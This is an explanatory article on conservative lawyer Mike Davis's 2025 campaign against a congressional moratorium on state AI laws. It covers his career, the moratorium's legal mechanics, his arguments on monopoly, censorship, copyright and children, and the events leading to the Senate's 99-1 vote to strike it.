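# Mike Davis's conservative opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws

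## Who Mike Davis is and what the moratorium would have done

Mike Davis, born in 1977, is an American conservative lawyer, political strategist and lobbyist. He founded the Article III Project, a group that campaigns for judges friendly to President Donald Trump. In June 2025 he campaigned against a provision in the Republican budget bill, which politicians on both sides called the moratorium, that would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Davis's opposition grew out of a hostility to large technology companies that he had made public by 2019, and it put him at odds with investors and officials in Trump's coalition who wanted light regulation of AI.

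### Career and access to Trump

Davis grew up in Des Moines and earned both his degrees at the University of Iowa, finishing law school in 2004. He then worked in George W. Bush's White House, where he met Neil Gorsuch and helped him get a senior Justice Department job, according to ABA Journal's *Mike Davis trolls the left online*, a Washington Post profile from October 2024. Gorsuch soon became a judge on the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver, and Davis became his clerk in 2006. After the clerkship, Davis spent nearly ten years as a civil litigator in Denver. When Trump nominated Gorsuch to the Supreme Court in 2017, Davis ran a publicity campaign for the nomination, and he clerked for Gorsuch during the justice's first four months on the Court.

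Later that year Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, then chairman of the Judiciary Committee, hired Davis as chief counsel for nominations. Davis oversaw the floor votes on 278 nominees, according to his Federalist Society biography. They included executive appointees as well as judges. One was Brett Kavanaugh, whose Supreme Court confirmation almost failed over sexual assault allegations that he denied. Grassley's communications director recalled that Davis sent allies and reporters so many updates a day that colleagues struggled to keep up.

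He took that method with him when he left the Senate in 2019 and started the Article III Project, named after the part of the Constitution that sets up the federal courts. The group says it generated more than two million citizen contacts to senators during three Supreme Court confirmations. Davis goes on friendly programs, above all Steve Bannon's "War Room" podcast, and tells the audience whom to call. He counted over 4,200 media appearances in the two years before the 2024 election.

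Davis campaigns against the technology companies through a separate organization, the Internet Accountability Project, which presses for stricter privacy rules and antitrust enforcement. It launched in September 2019 with Davis at its head, according to The Sociable's *Internet Accountability Project launches to take on big tech’s ‘bad acts’* (2019). (Biographies that date it to 2021 are wrong.) VICE's *GOP Activists Just Formed a Dark Money Group to Go to War* identified it as a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Oracle, a database company and commercial rival of Google, gave it between $25,000 and $99,999 in 2019, according to a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post, *Oracle funding dark money group Internet Accountability Project to fight big tech*. Oracle was then fighting Google in the Supreme Court over copyright, and Davis's group filed a brief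 on Oracle's side. Davis confirmed the donation to make clear that Oracle had not paid for the brief, SiliconANGLE (2020) reported. The donation is weak evidence about who, if anyone, was paying for his AI campaign six years later.

The two organizations raised about $1 million between them up to 2022. According to their tax filings, nearly $700,000 of that went to Davis or a business he owns. Davis told the Post that the money went only to the business, which paid his team, and that he had personally put over $2.5 million into the Article III Project.

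Davis advises Trump from outside the government, chiefly on judges. He is not Trump's personal lawyer, though people sometimes call him that. Todd Blanche, whom Trump made acting attorney general in April 2026, once held that job, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). FRONTLINE's *Mike Davis*, an interview from April 2025, bills Davis as "Trump Legal Adviser", and in it he counts himself among "people on the outside". He still has access to Trump, who praised him by name at a rally in October 2024 and privately floated him for attorney general. A political committee that Trump controlled also gave one of Davis's nonprofits $150,000 that year. Warren and her fellow signatories, relying on the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Davis speaks to the president frequently.

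### Paid antitrust work

Companies also pay Davis for help with the government, and the best-documented case took place during the same months as his campaign against the moratorium. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, a competitor in business wireless networks, for $14 billion. Davis cheered the lawsuit on X. That same month HPE hired him and two other men to lobby the administration for the purchase, as Judge P. Casey Pitts recounts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). The department's antitrust lawyers rejected HPE's offers in May and June because they wanted HPE to sell much more of the combined business. HPE then appealed to more senior officials, who agreed to a settlement on 27 June, four days before the Senate voted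 on the moratorium.

The most serious allegation comes from a sworn deposition by Roger Alford, a deputy to Gail Slater, who then ran the antitrust division. Alford testified that Slater told him about a heated phone call in which Davis warned her, "If you don't approve this settlement, I will destroy you." The Wall Street Journal reported the testimony in March 2026, in an investigation that drew on dozens of unnamed sources and portrayed Davis as a power in the antitrust division. According to the Washington Times (2026) summary of that investigation, Davis denied making the call and said he had pushed for the firing of two of Slater's deputies only because they had made "bogus" corruption allegations against him. A department spokesperson told the Journal that all its settlements are based on the merits.

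Pitts approved the HPE settlement in August 2026. He thanked the states that had opposed it for exposing "machinations" at the department, but found that they had not shown the settlement was against the public interest. Daily Journal's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval* (2026) reports that he also thought the merger may well lessen competition, but that he had no independent power to stop it.

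Bloomberg Government's *‘Good Riddance’* (2026), citing people familiar with Davis's work, reports that besides HPE he also worked for the real estate brokerage Compass and for Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, and that his fees reached hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. The same people told Bloomberg that he offered clients a way to go over Slater's head. Davis denied that and called the story "fake news". None of the three companies is among those he calls Big Tech, mainly Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, so the work gave him no obvious financial reason to oppose the moratorium. But it fits poorly with his reputation as an enemy of corporate concentration, and is relevant when weighing his arguments about monopoly.

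### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state law that conflicts with it. Frazier and Thierer (2025), two scholars sympathetic to the proposal, explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that Congress can also claim a whole field for itself or state outright which state laws it is displacing. The House chose the last approach, called express preemption. Congress may replace the state laws it preempts with federal rules, but it does not have to, and much of the later argument was about that choice.

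The House passed its version of the moratorium on 22 May 2025, as Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. For ten years after enactment, it would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term was the broadest, covering any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence human judgment. The ban would therefore have covered software that ranks job applicants as well as chatbots. It would have blocked enforcement of existing state laws as well as new ones.

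A state could still enforce a law that met one of these exceptions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment.
- Its primary purpose and effect was to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning or similar procedures in a way that helped the adoption of AI.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI design, performance, data handling, liability or the like, unless federal law imposed the requirement or it applied equally to non-AI systems doing comparable work.
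- Any fee or bond it charged was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The moratorium's practical effect depended mostly on its rule about comparable systems. In Frazier and Thierer's example, a general state privacy law would survive and bind AI companies like everyone else, but a later amendment requiring impact assessments only from companies that use AI models could be blocked while the rest of the law stayed in force. They advise states to write neutral laws, for instance by strengthening the discrimination rules for all automated lending decisions instead of passing a law about AI and loans. That works for lending, where older software does the same job, but much less well for a harm with no real non-AI counterpart, such as a chatbot that poses as a child's friend. The text also left "regulating" undefined, and Frazier and Thierer concede that courts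 might have read the ban narrowly, since judges often presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers.

Republicans created a second difficulty by putting the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill. The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end a filibuster, but the Byrd rule excludes "extraneous" provisions. A provision can fail this test because it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or because its effect is merely incidental to some other aim. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium's main effect was to limit state authority. Supporters answered that it belonged to a package with $500 million for AI modernization, and that a uniform national market would raise tax revenue, an argument that would make almost any deregulation a budget measure.

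Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision in early June to get past this obstacle. His version dropped the flat ban and tied the ten-year pause to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal fund for extending internet service. The bill added $500 million to BEAD, and a state that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Technically, this was no longer preemption, because a state could refuse the money and keep its laws.

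States' freedom to make that choice depended on how much money they stood to lose. Cruz said that only the new $500 million carried the condition. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the drafting could put the whole $42.5 billion at risk, much of which states had already planned to spend. A large state could easily have refused its share of the $500 million, but a poor rural state would have had little choice if its share of the $42.5 billion was at risk. Around 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, who advises on the Byrd rule, let the conditional version stay in the bill, but the dispute over the sum continued for the rest of the month.

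### The case for the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium cited the number of state bills. Frazier and Thierer count more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states, and warn of a "patchwork" in which a company must track up to fifty sets of rules. They point to two pending bills, one in New York and one in Illinois, that would each have required AI developers to file separate reports and undergo regular outside audits. A large company can comply with both, but a startup may not be able to, which is why venture capital firms backed preemption. The count overstates the burden, though, because most bills never become law.

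The constitutional part of the case is stronger. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and an AI model that one company trains in California serves users in all fifty. Congress has overridden state rules for this reason before. It barred states from regulating airline fares and routes in 1978, stopped them from blocking telecommunications services in 1996, and protected internet access from special taxes in 1998. Frazier and Thierer stress that in the telecommunications and internet tax laws, Congress removed state rules without writing a new regime to replace them. They also cite banking and medicines, but those examples support the other side, since federal regulators supervise both industries closely.

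They also argue that the moratorium would not have left people unprotected, because consumer protection, civil rights, product liability and privacy law would all have continued to apply to AI. They quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, had proposed the idea in 2024 as a "learning period" moratorium. Lawmakers would hold off on new AI rules for some years, let existing law deal with the harms that appeared, and regulate later with better knowledge. Cruz and others added that American developers would lose ground to Chinese competitors if they had to satisfy fifty legislatures while those competitors answered to one government. That argument assumes state laws would slow the leading developers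 appreciably, and in June 2025 few laws aimed at those developers were in force. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat who had signed a broad state AI law in 2024, also favored a federal pause.

### Who had come out against it by late June

On 16 May, before the House voted on the bill, forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who was then one of Trump's most loyal allies in the House, voted for the bill but announced on 3 June that she had not known the provision was there and would have voted no if she had. She threatened to oppose the bill when it came back from the Senate, which mattered because the House had passed it by only 215 votes to 214.

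On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a press secretary in Trump's first term, led the effort.

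## Davis's arguments against the moratorium, May and June 2025

While the governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their power to pass and enforce laws, Davis talked mostly about the companies that would gain if the states lost it. He made his fullest case on 23 June 2025 in a seven-minute exchange on "War Room", parts of which RedState (2025) transcribed. He added to it in posts and in interviews with The Verge, a technology news site. Much of his evidence concerned what Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple had done as internet companies, years before they sold AI.

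### Market power and Section 230

Davis told the "War Room" audience that these four "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" had been crushing competitors and canceling conservatives for decades. He said the government had made this possible by giving them "section 230 immunity and antitrust amnesty", and he presented the moratorium as another such favor.

Section 230 is part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under its main rule, a website does not count as the publisher of what other people post there. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook. A second rule protects sites that remove material they consider objectionable, if they act in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

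In a 2026 Fox Business column, *30 years of Section 230 is more than enough*, Davis argues that the law helped produce monopolies. In his account, Congress assumed that users would leave a platform that removed too much, but Facebook bought Instagram, Google bought YouTube, regulators tolerated it, and the companies grew so large that even people who distrust them have to use them. *The House Judiciary Republican Agenda for Taking on Big Tech* (2021) makes a similar argument but proposes narrowing the law's immunity, while Davis wants Congress to repeal it. Repeal might not do what he hopes, because platforms' right to moderate rests largely on the First Amendment, and a company liable for its users' posts would have a reason to remove more of them.

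Davis used the word "amnesty" at least as early as July 2020, in the Townhall column *House Judiciary Republicans Must Oppose Big Tech’s Antitrust Amnesty*, which compares lenient antitrust enforcement to amnesty for illegal immigrants. In it he wrote: "We do not need new statutes. We do not need new regulations." He also warned against "industry-wide regulations that will disproportionately harm small businesses", an argument close to the one Cruz and Thierer made for the moratorium five years later. He had changed his mind about statutes by April 2024, when he led a letter asking Senate Republicans to pass antitrust reforms, according to Townhall's *Mike Davis' Internet Accountability Project Calls on Senate Republicans* (2024).

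Davis's comparison between Section 230 and the moratorium is inexact. Section 230 blocks lawsuits even under ordinary law, such as defamation. The moratorium would have blocked rules that single out AI, but not ordinary law, so a family could still have sued a chatbot's maker over a defective product. The comparison works better as a warning about how long such protections last. Congress wrote Section 230 for start-ups in the dial-up era, and it now protects some of the richest companies in the world.

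The premise about lax antitrust enforcement was out of date by 2025. Harper (2025), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had brought monopolization cases against Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. Davis half conceded this on "War Room", saying "we're finally holding them accountable". The moratorium would not have stopped those cases, which rest on federal law, but it could have blocked some newer competition rules. Colorado and several cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia, ban software that landlords use to set rents. A Democratic release from the Senate Commerce Committee on the later compromise, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, lists those bans among the laws at risk.

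Supporters of the moratorium said it would protect competition. Cruz posted on 9 May that Big Tech would corner the market if there were no small AI companies (The Daily BS, 2025). In his House testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of regulatory definitions and liability threats. Those burdens could be real, but a legislature can exempt small companies without exempting Google. Texas's social media law, for example, applies only to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. The moratorium had no size limit, so it would have protected the largest developers as fully as the smallest.

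Davis's list of monopolists also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not have decades of market dominance for him to cite. Bannon, by contrast, named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and the White House AI adviser David Sacks as his targets after the vote, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

### Censorship and the Florida and Texas laws

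On the day of the "War Room" appearance, Davis posted on X that the moratorium would give Big Tech "the green light to censor conservatives". He told Bannon's audience that Florida and Texas had passed laws that made such censorship harder, but that under the moratorium "these AI companies can just ignore those laws" and it would be "open season on conservative users".

Texas and Florida passed these laws in 2021, after Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump over the January 6 riot. The Texas law, HB 20, bars the largest platforms from moderating content based on the user's viewpoint, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton* explains. Florida's law, SB 7072, bars platforms from banning political candidates and sets rules for how they rank posts, explain removals and publish their standards.

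Davis's reading that the moratorium would have reached these laws is plausible, because much of the software that platforms use to filter and rank posts would have counted as an automated decision system. But a ban on viewpoint discrimination applies whether an employee or a program removes the post, so it could have come under the House's exception for rules that treat AI and comparable systems alike. Florida's ban on "post-prioritization or shadow banning algorithms" for posts by or about candidates would have been the state's provision most exposed to the moratorium, because it names algorithms. Florida could still have pointed out that the law defines post-prioritization as any action by a platform to rank content, without mentioning software.

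Davis was also describing the wrong version of the bill. By 23 June the Senate was considering Cruz's rewrite, which tied the moratorium to broadband money, as Mintz (2025) explained that week. Under that version, a company could have ignored a Texas law only if Texas had taken the money and stopped enforcing the law.

The larger problem with the argument is that courts had already blocked the parts of these laws that Davis cared about. A federal judge blocked most of HB 20 in December 2021. An appeals court let it take effect in May 2022, but the Supreme Court soon restored the block, according to the timeline in *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of two trade groups suing both states. In Florida, the courts left only a few disclosure rules in effect, such as a duty to publish moderation standards.

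The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024. It sent the cases back because neither appeals court had compared each law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. This was not a final ruling against either state, but the majority wrote that the First Amendment protects the expressive choices a platform makes when it applies its own standards to a feed. It added that Texas was "not likely to succeed" in enforcing its law against feeds like Facebook's, a passage CCIA (2025) quoted to the trial court.

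Florida has not done much better since. In *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida declined to rule for either side without a trial. Florida had argued that the First Amendment does not apply because algorithms choose what users see. Hinkle disagreed because people write the standards that the algorithms carry out. He also observed that a platform could not literally obey the ban on post-prioritization without shutting down, because every post must appear above or below some other post.

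Davis's argument would be stronger if it focused on laws that states might want to pass later. The moratorium would have run until 2035, and a state that wanted to forbid political bias in chatbots would have needed an AI law, the kind the moratorium targeted. The Supreme Court has left some room for such laws. The *Moody* majority said it was not ruling on feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that automation might weaken the link between a moderation decision and anyone's protected speech. Still, a state that told a company which political views its chatbot must express would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

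### Copyright

Davis's complaint about copyright began with a fight inside the administration. On 8 May 2025, Trump fired Carla Hayden, head of the Library of Congress, which includes the Copyright Office. On 9 May, the office released a draft report on training AI with copyrighted works. On 10 May, the White House dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, by email, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Terminates US Copyright Office Director in New Shakeup* (2025).

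The report dealt with fair use, the rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. According to Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025), the report said that whether a use was fair would depend on which works a company used, where it got them and what it did with them. The office thought a company went beyond fair use if it copied vast numbers of works to make competing material for sale, especially if it obtained them illegally. It also thought government intervention would be premature, because companies were starting to sign licenses.

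Davis responded to Perlmutter's firing on Truth Social, writing that "tech bros" were going to steal creators' copyrights and that this was "100% unacceptable". Trump reposted the message even though he had fired her. Nguyen reports in *Elon Musk's apparent power play at the Copyright Office completely backfired* that sources who spoke to The Verge blamed Musk and Sacks. Officials gave no reason for the dismissal, and Perlmutter sued to challenge it. If technology investors did arrange the firing, they gained little, because the men the administration picked to take over were Justice Department lawyers with a record of hostility to the industry or ties to the populists.

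In June Davis extended the complaint to the moratorium. He said on "War Room" that the companies "think that we should steal like China to compete against China". He predicted that AI would destroy the creative industry and the news media, particularly conservative outlets that depend on advertising and clicks. He had already told The Verge that letting large platforms make money from everyone's content is "the opposite of fair use".

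That is a much firmer claim than the Copyright Office made, and judges did not adopt it. On the day of Davis's appearance, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown harm to their market, but he warned that training without permission would often be illegal. "Stealing" is a poor description of AI training as a whole, but a reasonable word for some of what happened. RedState describes internal Meta documents in which employees, finding licenses too slow and expensive, got approval to use a huge database of pirated books. The line about China also does not resolve the practical worry that American developers might fall behind if they paid for material that Chinese developers took for free. Davis's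 position is that the United States should not copy China's methods, whatever the consequences.

A ban on state laws would probably have changed little here, because copyright is federal law and federal courts would have gone on hearing the authors' cases. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *We Still Need a Moratorium on State AI Regulation* makes this point against the copyright lobby. States also cannot write their own copyright codes for AI training, because the federal Copyright Act overrides state rights equivalent to copyright.

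The moratorium did threaten state protections for creators, though these differed from copyright. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects artists' voices and likenesses from AI imitation, and copyright does not cover a person's voice. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, observed that laws like it "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs", in comments that appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The group was discussing the later compromise, but the same fact would have made it hard for Tennessee to rely on the House's exception for equal treatment. California had also passed a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data from January 2026, which could help an author find out whom to sue. Those two laws are a better argument for creators than the one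 Davis gave on "War Room", where he treated the federal dispute and the state laws as one issue.

### Children

Davis said less about children than about speech or copyright. He told The Verge that the "AI oligarchs" wanted to "harm kids for profit", but in his published remarks from these weeks he did not explain how the moratorium would let them do so. Other conservatives did, including Tutor (2025), who wrote in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* that the moratorium would paralyze state efforts to protect children online, including laws against AI-generated sexual images of them.

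The Commerce Committee Democrats listed bills specifically about chatbots. A New York proposal would have required companies to give out suicide hotline information when their chatbots mentioned self-harm. Minnesota was considering banning minors from using companion chatbots recreationally, and North Carolina was considering a "duty of loyalty" that chatbot platforms would owe their users. The consumer protection and product liability laws that would have stayed in force mostly let people sue after a child has been harmed, while the New York bill would have required companies to act beforehand. The New York bill also had no obvious non-AI equivalent, so the exception for equal treatment would have been little help.

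The moratorium could also have affected some ordinary social media laws. In 2024 Florida banned accounts for children under 14 and required parental consent at 14 and 15. The law applies only to platforms that use algorithms together with one of several addictive features, so a company could have argued that it regulates recommendation software and fell under the moratorium. White (2026) reported in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* that a federal appeals court let Florida enforce it in October 2026, finding that it was probably content-neutral and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The moratorium could therefore have blocked a law that works. Davis had instead discussed two laws that courts had largely blocked.

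Federal law still limited how states could protect children after the moratorium was kept out of the budget bill. In July 2026 another appeals court found that Section 230 preempts part of a Texas law that required online services to monitor and filter what minors can see, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026). The ruling partly supports Davis's view that Section 230, passed in 1996, still hinders state efforts to protect children.

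### Federalism

Some opponents of the moratorium objected to any federal takeover. Greene called it "a violation of state rights", and Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said that Congress should let the states experiment and not set a federal standard yet. Davis also appealed to states' rights, but he complained that Congress would override state AI laws and put nothing in their place. He did not claim that it lacked the power to override them. Davis told The Verge that he asked Trump's advisers, "Why the hell do we want to give them 10 years of AI amnesty?" He later accepted federal preemption on conditions, and South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* reports that he acknowledged the industry's concern about inconsistent state laws.

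This position was legally safer than the states' rights argument. Supporters of the moratorium answered that argument by citing Congress's power over interstate commerce, as *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (Associated Press, 2025) recounts, and they were right that this power covers AI services. But the absence of federal rules might still have made the moratorium vulnerable in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a preemption law must regulate private parties, and that Congress may not simply order states not to legislate. The Court said that the airline deregulation law passes this test because it gives airlines a right to operate free of state price rules, subject to certain federal constraints. Defenders of the House text could have argued that it gave AI developers a similar right, but the text imposed no new federal constraints on them. Davis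 could therefore have objected to the lack of federal rules on constitutional as well as policy grounds, though he does not seem to have done so.

Cruz's Senate version relied on Congress's power to spend, which raised a different question. Bannon complained that it forced Republican states to choose between protecting their citizens from AI and getting them rural internet. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to grants if they are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and are not coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway money to raise the drinking age to 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it stopped Congress from threatening all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. A condition on the new $500 million would probably have survived. Even the whole $42.5 billion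 was small next to Medicaid, but states had made plans on the old terms and could have objected to new ones. They could also have argued that a condition on chatbot laws was unrelated to the purpose of broadband funding.

Davis's published remarks from May and June do not mention catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Greene came closer when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. She also said that "humanity is in danger", though she was talking largely about jobs. Other conservatives on Davis's side were hostile to the subject. Cochrane, a Heritage Foundation researcher who wanted states to stay free to act, proposed that Congress override "high-risk bills" that would impose what he called "doomer AI standards" on the whole country. Davis's arguments did not rule out such an override. A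 federal law that dealt with monopoly, censorship, copyright and children could have met all his stated objections and still overridden state rules on the most dangerous models.

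## The five-year compromise and the 99-1 vote, 29 June to 1 July 2025

In the last week of June 2025, the moratorium's opponents in the Senate nearly had the votes to remove it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so an amendment to strike the provision could pass with four Republican votes if every Democrat backed it. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed four Republicans who were already firmly against the moratorium: Ron Johnson, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that two more, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had voiced concerns. On 25 June Blackburn wrote to John Thune, the majority leader, asking him to remove the provision.

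Cruz needed to win at least one of them back, and on Sunday 29 June he reached a deal with Blackburn. She agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz likelier to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on how online platforms treat minors, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

### The terms of the compromise

The deal cut the pause from ten years to five. It kept the condition on the new $500 million fund but exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their name, image, likeness or voice). Blackburn wanted that last exemption to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

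The exemptions came with a condition, which Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis that the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) put online at 9:55 that night. Earlier drafts had exempted "generally applicable" laws. The new text listed Blackburn's categories as examples of such laws, but exempted them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems in achieving their broader purposes. The list ended with the common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions, and a comma separated it from the condition. Arnold and Bullock took the comma as a strong sign that the condition applied to the whole list, and concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely have lost their protection.

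Suppose Minnesota had taken the money and then passed the bill it was considering to keep minors off recreational companion chatbots. As a child online safety law, it would have been on the exempt list. But if the state tried to enforce it, the chatbot company could probably have sued to stop it, since Arnold and Bullock thought private companies could enforce the moratorium in court. The company would have had a straightforward argument that the burden was disproportionate, because the law applied to AI products but not to websites where children exchange messages with human strangers. It could also have called the burden undue because requiring parental consent would protect children with less burden. Minnesota would have answered that a ban was a reasonable way to achieve the law's purpose, and it might have won, but appeals could have stretched the case over much of the five years. A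 law requiring every website to remove sexual images of children, however they were produced, would have been much safer from such a challenge.

The condition therefore mainly threatened laws written with AI in mind. A coalition of more than 130 organizations made this point on 30 June, in a statement that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The coalition said that many recent child-safety laws burden AI systems "by design" because they respond to problems that algorithms created.

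Thierer read the condition differently in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, accusing some opponents of scaring people about loopholes and predicting that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI under other names. States might well have done so, but that would not have helped Minnesota, whose bill was openly about chatbots. Thierer also thought the new list only clarified what the earlier text already exempted. If so, Blackburn had gained very little beyond the shorter term. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the condition might bring a flood of lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork.

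### Why Davis called it "worse than the original"

Davis told Bannon on Monday morning that the compromise was "terrible" and "actually worse than the original". On "War Room", the two men said tech lobbyists had put a "semi-truck sized" loophole in the text that would end legal protections for children and content creators. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee quoted them in a press release that day, alongside the ACLU and the AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation.

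The AFL-CIO explained better than Davis did how a shorter moratorium could be worse. The earlier text had not affected ordinary negligence and fraud suits. The compromise applied the burden condition even to the common law, whether the condition covered the whole list or only its last item. Arnold and Bullock thought a rule as general as negligence was unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, which limits the danger. But the text said "undue *or* disproportionate", so a company could have objected to a burden that every other industry also carried. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) reached the same conclusion as Davis.

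Calling the compromise worse than the original is still too simple, because it would have expired in 2030 instead of 2035. But for someone trying to defeat the moratorium, it was certainly more dangerous, because Blackburn, the original's best-known Republican critic in the Senate, had put her name on it.

### Monday 30 June

Most of what is known about Davis's day comes from Nguyen's reporting for The Verge, which relied largely on Davis and Bannon for its account of the private calls. According to Bannon, Davis phoned him at 8 a.m. and asked to take over the first hour of "War Room". Bannon had other parts of the budget bill to cover and thought Blackburn's deal had settled the AI question. Davis persuaded him, and they and other guests spent hours on air attacking the "AI amnesty" and telling viewers to contact their senators.

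Davis said afterwards that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators", which is his own figure. Spread evenly, that is 90 contacts per senator, enough for an office to notice in a day but hardly a match for his boast that "we lit up their Senate switchboards, all day and all night". Issue One, a nonprofit that also campaigned against the moratorium, says it mobilized more than 60,000 people. Davis's callers were fewer, but Republican senators probably gave them more weight because they were Trump supporters contacting a mostly Republican target list on the day of the vote.

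As soon as Davis went off air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He says he promised her as many calls and texts from his audience as she needed and told her, "don't think you have to compromise." According to Transformer's newsletter that week, Davis had reportedly been calling her office too.

By 2 p.m., lobbyists who favored the moratorium were getting nervous. "Sounds like Sen. Blackburn will be offering an amendment to strip," one of them texted Nguyen. Thierer told her he had almost given up writing anything meant to stay current for more than a day. Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the provision.

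At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on "War Room" that Blackburn had abandoned the deal. A Republican aide was telling reporters the opposite, but Bannon said he had just heard it from her. She confirmed it at 8 p.m. in a statement that called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Bannon's early knowledge is good evidence that he was in touch with her, but it does not show that he had persuaded her.

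When Axios (2025) asked whether Blackburn was negotiating further changes to the text, her spokesperson said she now wanted the whole provision out. At 9 p.m. Blackburn filed an amendment to remove it, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and the Democrats made 50 votes, and a tie would have defeated the amendment unless the vice president broke it in their favor. Then Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, signed on as a cosponsor. The Congressional Record (2025) for that session also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor. At around 10 p.m., Cruz was still telling reporters that "the night is young".

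### Trump's silence

Cruz's best remaining hope was a public endorsement from Trump, which would have put pressure on wavering Republicans and given them an excuse to vote for an unpopular provision. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite what Davis described as heavy pressure from Cruz, Sacks and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He told The Verge that he had also urged "the key people in the Trump administration" not to support the moratorium.

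Sacks and Lutnick publicly backed the provision. Lutnick posted that it would let American companies develop critical technology "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". Lobbyists heard a rumor that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but none came. Davis is the only source for his claim that he texted the president, and there is no evidence that a text from him kept Trump quiet.

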